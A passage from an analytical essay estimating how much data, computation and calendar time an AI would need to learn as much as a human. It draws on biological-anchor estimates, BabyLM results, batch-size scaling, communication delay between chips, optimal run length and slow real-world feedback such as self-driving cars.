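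*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post on research done at Epoch AI, concludes that for this reason the formula can't give a usable forecast. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company can take months or years to do so, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback sooner, from a meeting or a week's sales, and nobody knows how to divide the job into such pieces and weigh them. A developer can also do most of the training on quick tasks and only a little on slow ones. The post suggests leaning towards shorter horizons, since researchers have often found quick tasks that help a model learn slow ones.

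That seems right for skills that a teacher can break into parts. Efficient learning is less clearly one of them, and it was the skill that led Cotra to long horizons.

The exponent α is uncertain too. Under DeepMind's 2022 rule of 20 tokens per parameter, data grows in direct proportion to model size, so α is 1. Cotra's network would then need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times her figure. Boaz Barak notes in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* that, with this scaling, a model 100 times as large takes 10,000 times as much computation to train.

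### Training on a child's share

A more direct way to compare people with machines is to give a machine as much data as a child gets and see what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has done this with language every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), about 29 million of the 100 million words that the organisers supply come from recorded conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, and most of the rest from film subtitles and a simplified Wikipedia. The newest round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps both limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

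Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. On BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs, the winner of the first round got about 85% right, compared with about 89% for individual people. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed models from the first three rounds and related studies, and found that models trained on realistic amounts of data generally fall short of people.

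A gap of four points is small for a learner trained on a few millionths of the text Qwen3 was given. But the test makes the task easier by pairing each wrong sentence with a correct one, whereas a person can recognise a wrong sentence on its own. The models also get more practice than the word limit suggests. In the third round they could go through their data ten times, for a total of a billion words in the larger track. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no justification for this, and that a child hears each sentence once. Some learning from memory is plausible, but ten complete passes is a lot to assume.

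The models lag further behind in learning from a few examples. Large language models can often pick up a new task from instructions or a handful of examples in the prompt, without changing their parameters. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to use this ability to reduce the computing their tests required, but found that models trained on so little data didn't reliably have it. They cite research in which the parts of a network responsible for this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 20 to 40 times a child's 100 million words. Children plainly learn from a few examples well before they have heard that much.

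The competition has also tested several guesses about why children do so well. One is that parents speak to them simply. Bazin and colleagues found that child-like data had mixed effects, and the winner of the third round's 10-million-word track used no speech directed at children. Another is that children meet easy sentences before hard ones. Many entrants ordered their data by difficulty, for example by sentence length, but this did not consistently help, though choosing the order according to the model's progress did. Adding pictures hasn't helped much either. In 2024 no entry in the track that combined text and images beat the organisers' own models. The most effective entries in 2025 changed the network's design or the training task. One winner learned to restore hidden words, and another learned from a larger model's feedback on what it wrote.

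These results concern grammar and a few other language skills, but a child is also learning to see. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking time. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances and trained a network to match each utterance to its frames.

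They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and asked it to choose the right picture out of four. On frames from the child's own recordings it was right 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. CLIP, trained on about 10,000 times as many pairs of words and images, scored 67%. The network generalised less well to photographs of single objects against a plain background, where its accuracy fell to 35%.

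Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of the same child's video, without words or labels, then measured how useful the networks' internal descriptions of images were for other tasks. On average, the best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

In 2021, Emin Orhan estimated that a network would need between a million and a billion years of this kind of video to match people at recognising objects. His 2023 estimate was about 2.3 years. The first assumed an increase only in the amount of video, while the second also assumed a larger network and sharper images. Both are extrapolations, and the second goes well beyond the largest experiment, which used 5,000 hours of video and 633 million parameters. The difference between the estimates reflects the training setup more than any fixed need for data.

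### A large model trained briefly

Orhan's second estimate fits the idea that people learn quickly because they have very large brains. Large networks usually learn more from each example than small ones, and a brain is very large for the amount of experience it gets.

Shulman argues that people stop learning too early for the size of their brains, and on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 he gave the risk of dying before adulthood as one reason. If small animals have a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand will survive a 30-month childhood. An animal's chance of reaching adulthood therefore falls exponentially as childhood gets longer, while a developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays about ten times as much.

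*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) estimates how briefly a brain trains for its size. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but goes through only about 10⁹ data points, one for each second of thirty years. If brains followed DeepMind's rule for language models, a smaller network trained for longer could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the best use of a brain's computation would involve about 10,000 lifetimes of data.

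The rule itself gives a much larger number, two million lifetimes, if a person takes in one data point a second. The rate would have to be 200 a second to bring this down to 10,000. Either rate might be reasonable, because nobody knows how much sight and sound is equivalent to one token of text.

Size can't explain most of the human advantage if brains follow the same law as language models. DeepMind's 2022 study fitted this formula to its results:

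error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Making the network enormous removes the middle term but leaves the last one unchanged. An infinitely large network would still need about one-ninth as much data as a network that reached the same error with the least possible computation. That saves about one order of magnitude, but the gap in data between Qwen3 and a child is more than five.

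For the brain's 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points, the formula gives the same error as for a network of about 250 million parameters trained on about 8 billion tokens. Training this smaller network would take roughly 50,000 times less computation, which agrees with Davidson and Houlden. But it would have less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters and a small fraction of its text, and GPT-3 itself is clearly less capable than a competent adult. If we count 200 data points a second, the equivalent network has about 19 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens, which is still an ordinary language model of the early 2020s.

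The formula describes text, and a brain is far outside the range of sizes DeepMind tested. Even so, if a brain were just a huge, briefly trained language model, people would be much less capable than they are. Shulman likewise says that brains are more efficient than current models even though they stop learning so early.

### A better way of learning

The brain may therefore use a better learning algorithm. Sutskever suggested to Patel a way to tell whether people learn quickly for this reason or because evolution built in useful knowledge. Our ancestors have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people could easily have inherited a great deal of help with both. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have provided such help. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better learning algorithm in general.

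One part of it may be what researchers call a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can tell how badly it is going without an examiner. In Cotra's terms, a good value function shortens the horizon. Sutskever thinks a value function makes learning faster but doesn't make anything new possible, and he considers the models' poor ability to generalise a more basic problem. He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them.

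Cotra's simpler suggestion is that people can reason about what new information means and change their minds accordingly, whereas a standard training procedure applies the same rule to everything. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed will plan a new route immediately, but a network may need many examples of people taking other roads.

In some respects the brain should be at a disadvantage to an artificial network. Davidson and Houlden note that the brain's signals are slow and that each synapse can adjust only to nearby activity, while standard training adjusts every connection in a network according to the error in the final answer. A network can also use the same parameters in many places, which a brain cannot. If the brain still learns better, a machine that used the brain's method without these limits might need less experience than a person.

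The BabyLM results fit this explanation fairly well, since changes to the design and the training task helped more than changes to the data. They don't show that a much better algorithm is within reach, because none of those changes gave the models a child's ability to learn from a few examples. Sutskever also warned that neurons might do more computation than people think. In that case a machine could need no more experience than a person but far more FLOP to process each second of it.

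MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the overall gap in computation at about 100,000-fold. They guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP and that it would be as capable as a person, then divided by the 10²⁴ FLOP of one upbringing. Davidson and Houlden make a similar calculation with 10²⁸ FLOP and allow a range from 100 to a million. Neither calculation separates the computation used for extra experience from the computation used for each second of experience.

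### What evolution supplied

Sutskever's test rules out inherited knowledge of mathematics, but evolution also produced the brain's way of learning, so the two explanations overlap. A child may be born with some facts about the world, a good method for learning them, or both, and each possibility has different consequences for a machine.

The case for inherited facts is strongest in language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit endless possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Large language models learn grammar without any obvious constraint like this, which shows that experience alone can be enough, but they need thousands of times more words than a child hears. The BabyLM models come close to people on some tests after training on a number of words a child might hear, so any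 inherited grammar probably saves less experience than that gap suggests.

The head-camera studies weaken the case for vision in a similar way, since the networks had no built-in idea of what an object or a word was. The child did give them some help, though, because a head camera records what the child turns to look at. Whatever makes babies look at faces and moving things had already influenced which images the networks learned from.

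Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. If emotions provide part of the human value function, something fairly simple that evolved could be guiding everything a person learns. Sutskever thinks emotions might be simple enough to map out, in which case engineers could copy them with little effort.

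If engineers can't copy what evolution found, they may have to search for it themselves. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of what the search would cost if they did no better than nature. The first nerve cells appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, the typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses the nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumes a population of 10²¹:

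10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's figure is 10¹⁷ times the computation in one human upbringing. To check it, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. Both are meant as upper limits, since most living things turn energy into computation less efficiently than humans do, and most sunlight never reaches an animal. Cotra's figure is therefore probably too high, but a factor of two to five makes little difference to a number this large.

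A developer would also have no reason to copy evolution's waste. Populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, rather than to the size that would produce intelligence with the least computation, and many animals died by accident regardless of ability. By Cotra's figures, evolution used as much computation as AlphaStar, 10²³ FLOP, about every hundredth of a second. She gives a 10% probability that the evolution anchor is the right guide, and another 10% that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the anchor implies.

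## From total computation to calendar time

A brain running on 20 watts for a billion seconds uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours. A machine that needs a thousand times as much energy to learn the same things would use 5.6 gigawatt-hours. At the same efficiency, supplying that energy would take about 32,000 years at 20 watts, but a 100-megawatt data centre could do it in about 56 hours.

### The throughput limit in energy

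When power is the scarce resource, the throughput limit becomes

training time = (20 watts × 10⁹ seconds × energy ratio) ÷ power available

The energy ratio is the energy the machine needs divided by the energy a brain needs for the same education. The table assumes the work divides perfectly among all the chips.

| Power available | As efficient as a brain | 30 times less efficient | 1,000 times less | 1 million times less |
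|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts (one brain) | 32 years | 950 years | 32,000 years | 32 million years |
| 1 megawatt | 5.6 hours | 7 days | 230 days | 630 years |
| 100 megawatts | 3 minutes | 1.7 hours | 56 hours | 6.3 years |
| 1 gigawatt (about the largest AI data centre of 2026) | 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 5.6 hours | 230 days |

The energy ratio is the efficiency gap multiplied by the inefficiency factor. Rubin chips have a gap of about 30 if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With Cotra's median factor of 1,000, the ratio is 30,000, and a gigawatt of chips would need about a week to bring a mind to maturity. The same chips would take about 19 years to perform Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 10³⁰ FLOP. Cooling and idle time would make both durations several times longer.

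Some of the shortest times are impossible for a single mind. Fitting 32 years into 20 seconds means living through 50 million subjective seconds in every calendar second. A gigawatt can power that much computation, but the learner can use it only by running that fast or dividing its education among copies.

### How fast one mind could run

*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* starts from AlphaStar, whose training used 10²³ FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, the lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP would take 140 days, which works out to about 80 subjective seconds per calendar second.

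This shows that engineers could supply computation at that rate in 2019, but it does not show that one mind could use it, because AlphaStar trained on many matches at once. Byrnes accepts that the comparison holds only if a brain-like learner can be split across chips at least as well as AlphaStar was.

He therefore checks whether the chips could exchange signals fast enough. AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). By that measure, the best supercomputer of 2014 only just reached the low end of the brain's range, so training might take decades after all.

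Byrnes thinks the comparison exaggerates the problem. The TEPS test follows links between random points, so on a large machine nearly every step crosses between chips, whereas most connections in a brain are short. He imagines 400 chips, each simulating a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, and counts only the signals that would leave a cube. Long insulated fibres would carry between 3 × 10⁸ and 6 × 10⁹ signals a second, and short fibres that cross a boundary would add between 8 × 10⁹ and 1.6 × 10¹¹. The total is about three orders of magnitude below the AI Impacts figure.

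By this count, a network as fast as the 2014 supercomputer's could carry the traffic of a brain running at least 130 times faster than real time. But the number of short fibres is very uncertain. Using another method, Byrnes got about 17 times as many, which could cut the speed-up to about nine times. Using more chips also adds traffic, because cutting the brain into a thousand times as many cubes makes the total boundary between them ten times larger.

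Byrnes also argues more generally that training could be fast. Chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, and the brain's method must be very easy to split into parallel tasks, since billions of slow cells carry it out at once. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at splitting up the work, they could still run it at 100 times human speed. This is a reason to doubt that training must take decades, but it doesn't establish a particular speed.

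### Two weeks on how many chips?

By 2025 Byrnes expected training to be much faster, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that going from a random start to adult level will take "maybe a couple weeks". That looks inconsistent with his view that one gaming chip is enough for training, because a chip that ran a mind at human speed would need thirty years.

Byrnes reconciles the two claims in a footnote. One gaming chip is enough to do the training, but it might take many months rather than two weeks. He expects researchers to use at least ten or so H100s, which are far more powerful but still inexpensive to rent.

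The number of gaming chips needed to finish in two weeks depends on which of his statements is used. Fitting thirty years of learning into two weeks means going about 780 times faster than a human, which takes about 780 chips if each adds as much progress as one learner at human speed. If "many months" on one chip means nine months, 20 chips are enough. His estimate of total computation gives an answer in between. He expects training to need a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022, and he puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. A high-end gaming chip does roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so one chip would take a little over six years, and about 165 chips would be needed to finish in two weeks. Ten H100s, at 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s each, would take 23 days.

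Any of these would be affordable for a small company. The speed-up is harder to justify than the hardware. Byrnes assumes a gain of 100 times or more over a human upbringing, from running the mind faster, dividing its experience, and avoiding the ways people waste time. A 100-fold gain would shorten thirty years to about three and a half months. Finishing in two weeks would require a gain nearly eight times as large, or a much shorter education. Byrnes doesn't say how much each source contributes, but he points out that developers have a strong incentive to find the speed-up, since nobody would start a year-long run if a few months of work on the software could make it much shorter.

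### Can copies merge what they learn?

A reader of Byrnes's 2021 post objected that he worried too much about the speed of a single mind. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, trained in a few hours with hundreds or thousands of copies playing at once, each at an ordinary pace. If an artificial mind can learn the same way, the developer can shorten training just by running more copies.

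Byrnes turned this into a thought experiment about ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, each copy does something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether someone could then combine everything the copies learned into one model as good as one that had done all ten things in turn.

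He thought a machine learning engineer would say that copies can merge their lessons, because engineers do this all the time, and a biologist would say they can't, because brains never evolved to do it. He thought copies could probably merge lessons on very different subjects if they did so often, but that some lessons have to come in order. For example, people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both before advanced algebra. His post had assumed that merging was impossible, so he added a note that training might be faster than the post suggested.

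The reader replied that brains are no evidence against merging. Animals can't split in two and rejoin, so evolution would never have used merging even if the brain's learning method allowed it. The reader also argued that whatever rule neurons use to adjust themselves, each adjustment is a noisy guess that more experience would improve. For example, someone facing a maze full of deadly traps would rather watch many other people run through it first.

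Byrnes agreed that extra experience would help, but he wanted to know how much. It might cut the thirty years to fifteen, or five, or two, and he had no way to tell. This seems the right question. The arguments for merging show that copies are useful, but the calendar time depends on how much of the education has to happen in order:

calendar time = (years in order + remaining years ÷ number of copies) ÷ speed of each copy

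Suppose three of the thirty years must run in sequence, while the other 27 can be divided among copies. A thousand copies at human speed would take three years and ten days, and a million copies would save only about ten days more. Running each copy faster helps much more because it also shortens the three sequential years. Ten copies at 80 times human speed, the rate in Byrnes's AlphaStar example, would finish in 26 days.

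Cannell thinks developers will have many copies but little extra speed. His thousand linked graphics chips would run a thousand copies of a mind at about human speed, using roughly a megawatt. A million chips would run a million copies, but no faster. He considers a thousand parallel copies almost as good as a thousandfold speed-up, and expects them to get through a human lifetime of learning in about a month. If the learning could be divided perfectly among them, it would take 11 days. If a tenth of it had to happen in order, it would take three years.

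Ordinary training merges copies after every step, before they have had time to diverge, but developers can also merge them less often. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) considers 32 groups of chips training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters over links as slow as fast Wi-Fi. Exchanging updates after every step would take nearly four times as long as the computation. In a simulation of training time, merging the copies only once every 100 steps roughly doubled the speed, though the model needed more text to do equally well. Those copies trained separately for less than a minute of computing between merges, and they were all learning the same kind of thing. Byrnes's copies would be a harder test because they would spend an hour on quite different activities.

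### How many experiences fit into one step

In ordinary training, each step runs the network on a batch of examples, averages the parameter changes calculated from them, and updates the parameters once. Different chips can handle different examples, but each step has to wait for the one before it. A bigger batch therefore lets more chips work at once, but it shortens training only if it reduces the number of steps.

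McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when it does. Each example gives a noisy hint about which way to change the parameters. In a very small batch the average is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. In a very large batch the average is already almost exact, and doubling it wastes nearly all the extra computation. The change happens around the critical batch size, B_crit. Their result can take this form:

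steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

examples needed = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

B is the batch size, S_min is the fewest training steps that could be enough, and E_min is the fewest examples. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min ÷ S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples. At ten times that size, the steps fall to 1.1 times their minimum, but the examples rise to 11 times theirs.

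We can use these formulas to check Cannell's figure of a month. Suppose the education needs at least a billion subjective seconds, each second counts as one example, and the critical batch size is 1,000. A thousand copies running at human speed, merging what they learned after every second, would need two million steps and finish in 23 days. If the critical batch size were only 10, the same thousand copies would take 3.2 years and use about 100 times the minimum experience. Nobody knows which critical batch size is closer to that of a brain-like learner. People seem to learn from one moment at a time, so large batches aren't necessary, but they might still help.

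The 2018 experiments give some reason to expect a large critical batch. Across eight tasks, a simple measurement of the noise predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. That batch was tens of thousands of examples for recognising photographs and millions of moments of play for Dota 2. Harder tasks allowed larger batches. So did models that were already good, because their remaining mistakes were subtle and took more examples to detect. An adult's education is harder than Dota, so it might divide among even more copies. But the formulas apply only when examples can be used in any order, so they don't cover lessons that depend on earlier ones.

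Developers now enlarge the batch during training because the critical size rises, as *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) also finds. According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 went from 4 million to 16 million tokens per batch, and MiniMax-01, a Chinese model, went from 16 million to 128 million. It also reports that a small model, OLMo 1B, did slightly better with 43% fewer steps when the batch grew in this way. *Seesaw* (2025) cut the time spent on steps that have to happen in order by about 36%, with no loss of performance.

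Researchers disagree about how quickly batches can grow with the total amount of data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula to a large set of language-model training runs:

best batch size ≈ 0.67 × (training tokens)^0.57

This is the batch size that gives the best final model for a fixed amount of data, which isn't quite the same as the critical size. The 2018 equations imply that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data, but with the training methods now common, a batch can also be too small. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier law for the critical size, with an exponent of 0.47. Schaipp lists other published exponents for the best batch size, which range from 0.38 to 0.69.

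Under all the published exponents, poor sample efficiency raises the serial limit less than it raises the total computation, because a learner that needs more data can also process more of it at once. If a learner needs 100 times as much data and the batch size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.57, it needs only about seven times as many steps. Across the published range of exponents, it needs between four and 17 times as many.

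Adding copies that learn in parallel saves time only while there is new material to read. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models trained many times on a limited amount of text do best with smaller batches than usual, probably because the added noise reduces memorisation. Even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips could produce a better model than a large batch on more chips. A machine restricted to the amount of experience one child gets would be in a similar position. It might need little computation in total and still take a long time to mature, because adding copies would make it learn worse.

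The evidence is also less encouraging when a model learns by trial and error. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) kept the hardware fixed and found that larger batches cut the time to reach a target by up to 29%. Part of that saving comes from using the chips more fully, so it doesn't measure how much time extra chips would save. *Two Clocks* (2026) infers the critical batch size from how many more attempts a model needs when the batch is eight times larger. A model that needs no more attempts takes an eighth as many steps, while one that needs eight times as many attempts saves no steps. The critical size also falls when each step changes the parameters more, so it depends on both the training method and the task.

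### Delay between chips

Even with a perfect batch, each step takes some time. A language model consists of layers that have to run in order, and a message between chips takes about a microsecond however fast the connection is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turned this into a minimum training time:

shortest training time = 4 × L × t × (D ÷ B)

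L is the number of blocks of layers, and t is the shortest time for one matrix multiplication, including communication between chips. Each block needs two such multiplications in the forward pass and must wait for two more in the backward pass, which gives the factor of 4. D is the training data in tokens and B is the batch size, so D ÷ B is the number of training steps.

They use 100 blocks and 9 microseconds as typical values, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. With a batch of 4 million tokens and DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the minimum times below. The last column gives the throughput limit for a gigawatt of Rubin chips at peak efficiency.

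| Estimate | Total FLOP | Minimum set by delay | Minimum set by a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 27 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cotra's median factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 14 hours | 7 days |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10³⁰ | 19 days | 19 years |
| Cotra's medium-horizon median | 3 × 10³⁴ | 9 years | 560,000 years |

Delay matters less as total computation grows, because part of a larger budget goes into a bigger network and only the extra data adds steps. At one gigawatt, power is a tighter limit than delay for totals above about 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the delay column assumes a learner that resembles today's language models, so it can't be used to estimate the delay for a brain-like learner that needs many more steps, or for tasks in which the learner has to wait for feedback.

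A developer with unlimited power would still face limits, but at a higher total. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run, chips would start spending much of their time waiting at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because cutting the work into smaller pieces means moving more data for each operation. Beyond that point, each extra chip helps less. They estimate that a thousand times as many chips would do the work about 100 to 180 times faster. By their calculation, the run can't exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, because delay then becomes the limit and more chips don't help.

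Larger batches could raise these limits more than better hardware would. Even if delays fell tenfold and every chip had the fast links that now connect only a few neighbours, chips would stay busy only up to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch grows with the sixth root of total computation. If it grew with the cube root, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its models, chips could stay busy up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Under the 20-token rule, Schaipp's formula implies an exponent of about 0.28, which is between the sixth root and the cube root. The sixth root therefore looks too cautious. MiniMax-01's largest batch was already 32 times the 4 million tokens in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's example.

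So far, developers have had more trouble with the amount of data that chips exchange than with delay. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites a model in which communication takes 20% to 50% of the time, but delay accounts for a negligible share during training. But *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how small delays added up in the training of a model called Apertus. The chips sent many short messages, each with a fixed delay, which slowed large groups of chips even when the connections had spare capacity.

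Delay is a much tighter limit on simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a careful simulation might have to exchange signals once per simulated millisecond. If each exchange takes one microsecond, the simulation can run at up to 1,000 times human speed and simulate thirty years in 11 days. If each takes 9 microseconds, the limit is about 110 times human speed, and thirty years takes a little over three months. Finishing in Byrnes's two weeks would then require either delays close to the shortest engineers can achieve or gathering some of the experience in parallel. Byrnes expects the mind to fit on a single chip, which would avoid the delay between chips, but signals would still be delayed within the chip.

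### Why a very long run isn't worth starting

A developer facing a training run of several decades has another option, which is to wait for better computers. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long to wait. Suppose the computation a dollar buys grows at a steady rate g, and the developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T. Starting at time S gives

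computation per dollar = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

H₀ is what a dollar buys per year at the beginning. Waiting makes the exponential term larger but leaves less time to use the hardware. The total is greatest when its rate of change with S is zero:

g × (T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1 ÷ g

The best length for a run is therefore 1 ÷ g, whatever the deadline. If the run is longer than that, a short delay gains more from better hardware than it loses in running time.

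| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 2022 estimate | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms, 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets, 2022 estimates | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, newer estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Given the uncertainty in those rates, the best length could be from 6 to 14 months. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), quotes three separate estimates of progress in algorithms, which give best lengths of about 7 to 9 months when combined with the same hardware trend.

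A machine could therefore mature sooner than the longer times in the tables. If a run would take 19 years with today's hardware and algorithms, and both keep improving at the newer rates, the developer would finish soonest by waiting 2.3 years and then training for 8.6 months. The machine would be mature about three years from now. With progress in hardware alone, the wait would be nearly six years, the run 3.3 years, and the total about nine. These figures assume that the trends last that long, but hardware has limited room to improve.

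Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has the same effect as a fixed deadline, which developers don't usually have. Among the models released in any three months, the one trained with the most computation will tend to come from a developer that started at about the right time. A developer that rents its chips has even more reason to wait, because it can use a huge number briefly just before the deadline. Breakdowns and unexpected discoveries also favour shorter runs.

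The argument is weaker if the developer can improve the machine during the run. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a partly trained model can move to faster chips. If hardware improves at a rate of 0.3 a year, the 19-year learner would finish in a little over six years if it started today and always ran on the latest hardware. That is almost three years sooner than if the developer waited for the best moment to buy, but the developer would have to keep paying for new machines. New learning methods are harder to adopt partway through because they may not work with what the model has already learned. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for growing budgets and new hardware during the run but kept the method fixed from the start, and found that the best run length was 10.2 months.

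Waiting also helps much less when the serial limit sets the time. The growth rates describe how much computation a dollar buys, and lower prices do not shorten the delay between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in that delay may be the most engineers can achieve without a radically different technology. If a mind's sequential steps take three years on the fastest available hardware, a developer who waits for cheaper chips will probably just finish later. Waiting for better learning methods could still be justified if they reduced the number of steps.

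## Experience that cannot be hurried

Some steps that have to happen in order take place outside the computer. A robot learning to cook has to wait for the oven, and a machine learning to negotiate has to wait for the other person's answer. One learning to run a company may wait a year to find out whether a product sells. Suppose a dish bakes for forty minutes and the robot then spends ten minutes working out what went wrong. A chip a thousand times faster would cut the ten minutes to less than a second, but the baking would take just as long. A thousand attempts in a row would take 28 days instead of 35.

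### One attempt after another

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think most valuable skills are like this. They imagine raising a child strapped to a chair, who never moves or deals with other people and receives only sights, sounds, tastes and massage. Some combination of these might produce an adult who could stand up, walk away and go to college, but it would be hard to find, because people learn almost everything important by trying things in real time, seeing what happens, and using the lesson in the next task. This learning starts with seeing and walking, and for complex jobs it continues for about thirty years.

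A faster computer can help a learner get more out of each result, but it doesn't make the next result arrive sooner. One example is a chef who bakes a hundred soufflés and improves the technique after each one. A machine can't do this any faster than a person can. It could test a hundred fixed ratios of ingredients at once, since none of those tests depends on another, but it can't learn from the tenth soufflé before baking it. Learning from people has the same limit. A robot that asks a manager how to restock the shelves has to listen at the speed the manager talks, just as Turing's machine would have had to wait for its schoolmaster to type.

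They also doubt that machines will need much less practice than people. They argue that despite strong evolutionary pressure to shorten childhood, people still take many times longer to grow up than almost any other animal. This is one of their weaker arguments, because children spend much of that time growing physically, and adults keep them out of most jobs however quickly they learn. The length of childhood is therefore a poor guide to the minimum practice a skill requires.

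They base their estimate of a 40% chance that by 2043 someone will find a faster way to teach machines on this argument. The estimate assumes that the basic algorithms exist, and they say it may still be too high. One reason is that programs that learned games by playing against themselves had beaten programs that only studied records of human games, so watching experts seems a poor substitute for practice. Another is that a modern economy has a large number of jobs, many so open-ended that it is hard to say what a good record of the work would contain.

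They also wonder whether developers would attempt a difficult shortcut if they could already teach machines the way people teach children and be sure of success within a generation. Developers probably would, given how much money a company could make by having its machine chemists twenty years before its competitors.

### Seventeen years of learning to drive

The main evidence for slow feedback comes from comparing board games with driving. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 games a second. Each game cost almost nothing, and a simple rule determined the winner. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had not matched human drivers in performance or cost after 14 years of work. Companies had to pay for cars and staff to gather experience at the speed of traffic, and the industry had spent about $100 billion over a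 decade. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, the oldest from 1940, and counted 27 that had already proved too optimistic.

Waymo has made a lot of progress since then. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The regulator's figures for California show 1.53 million driverless rides that month (analysed in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The whole fleet was 4,488 cars in November, the number covered by a recall (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

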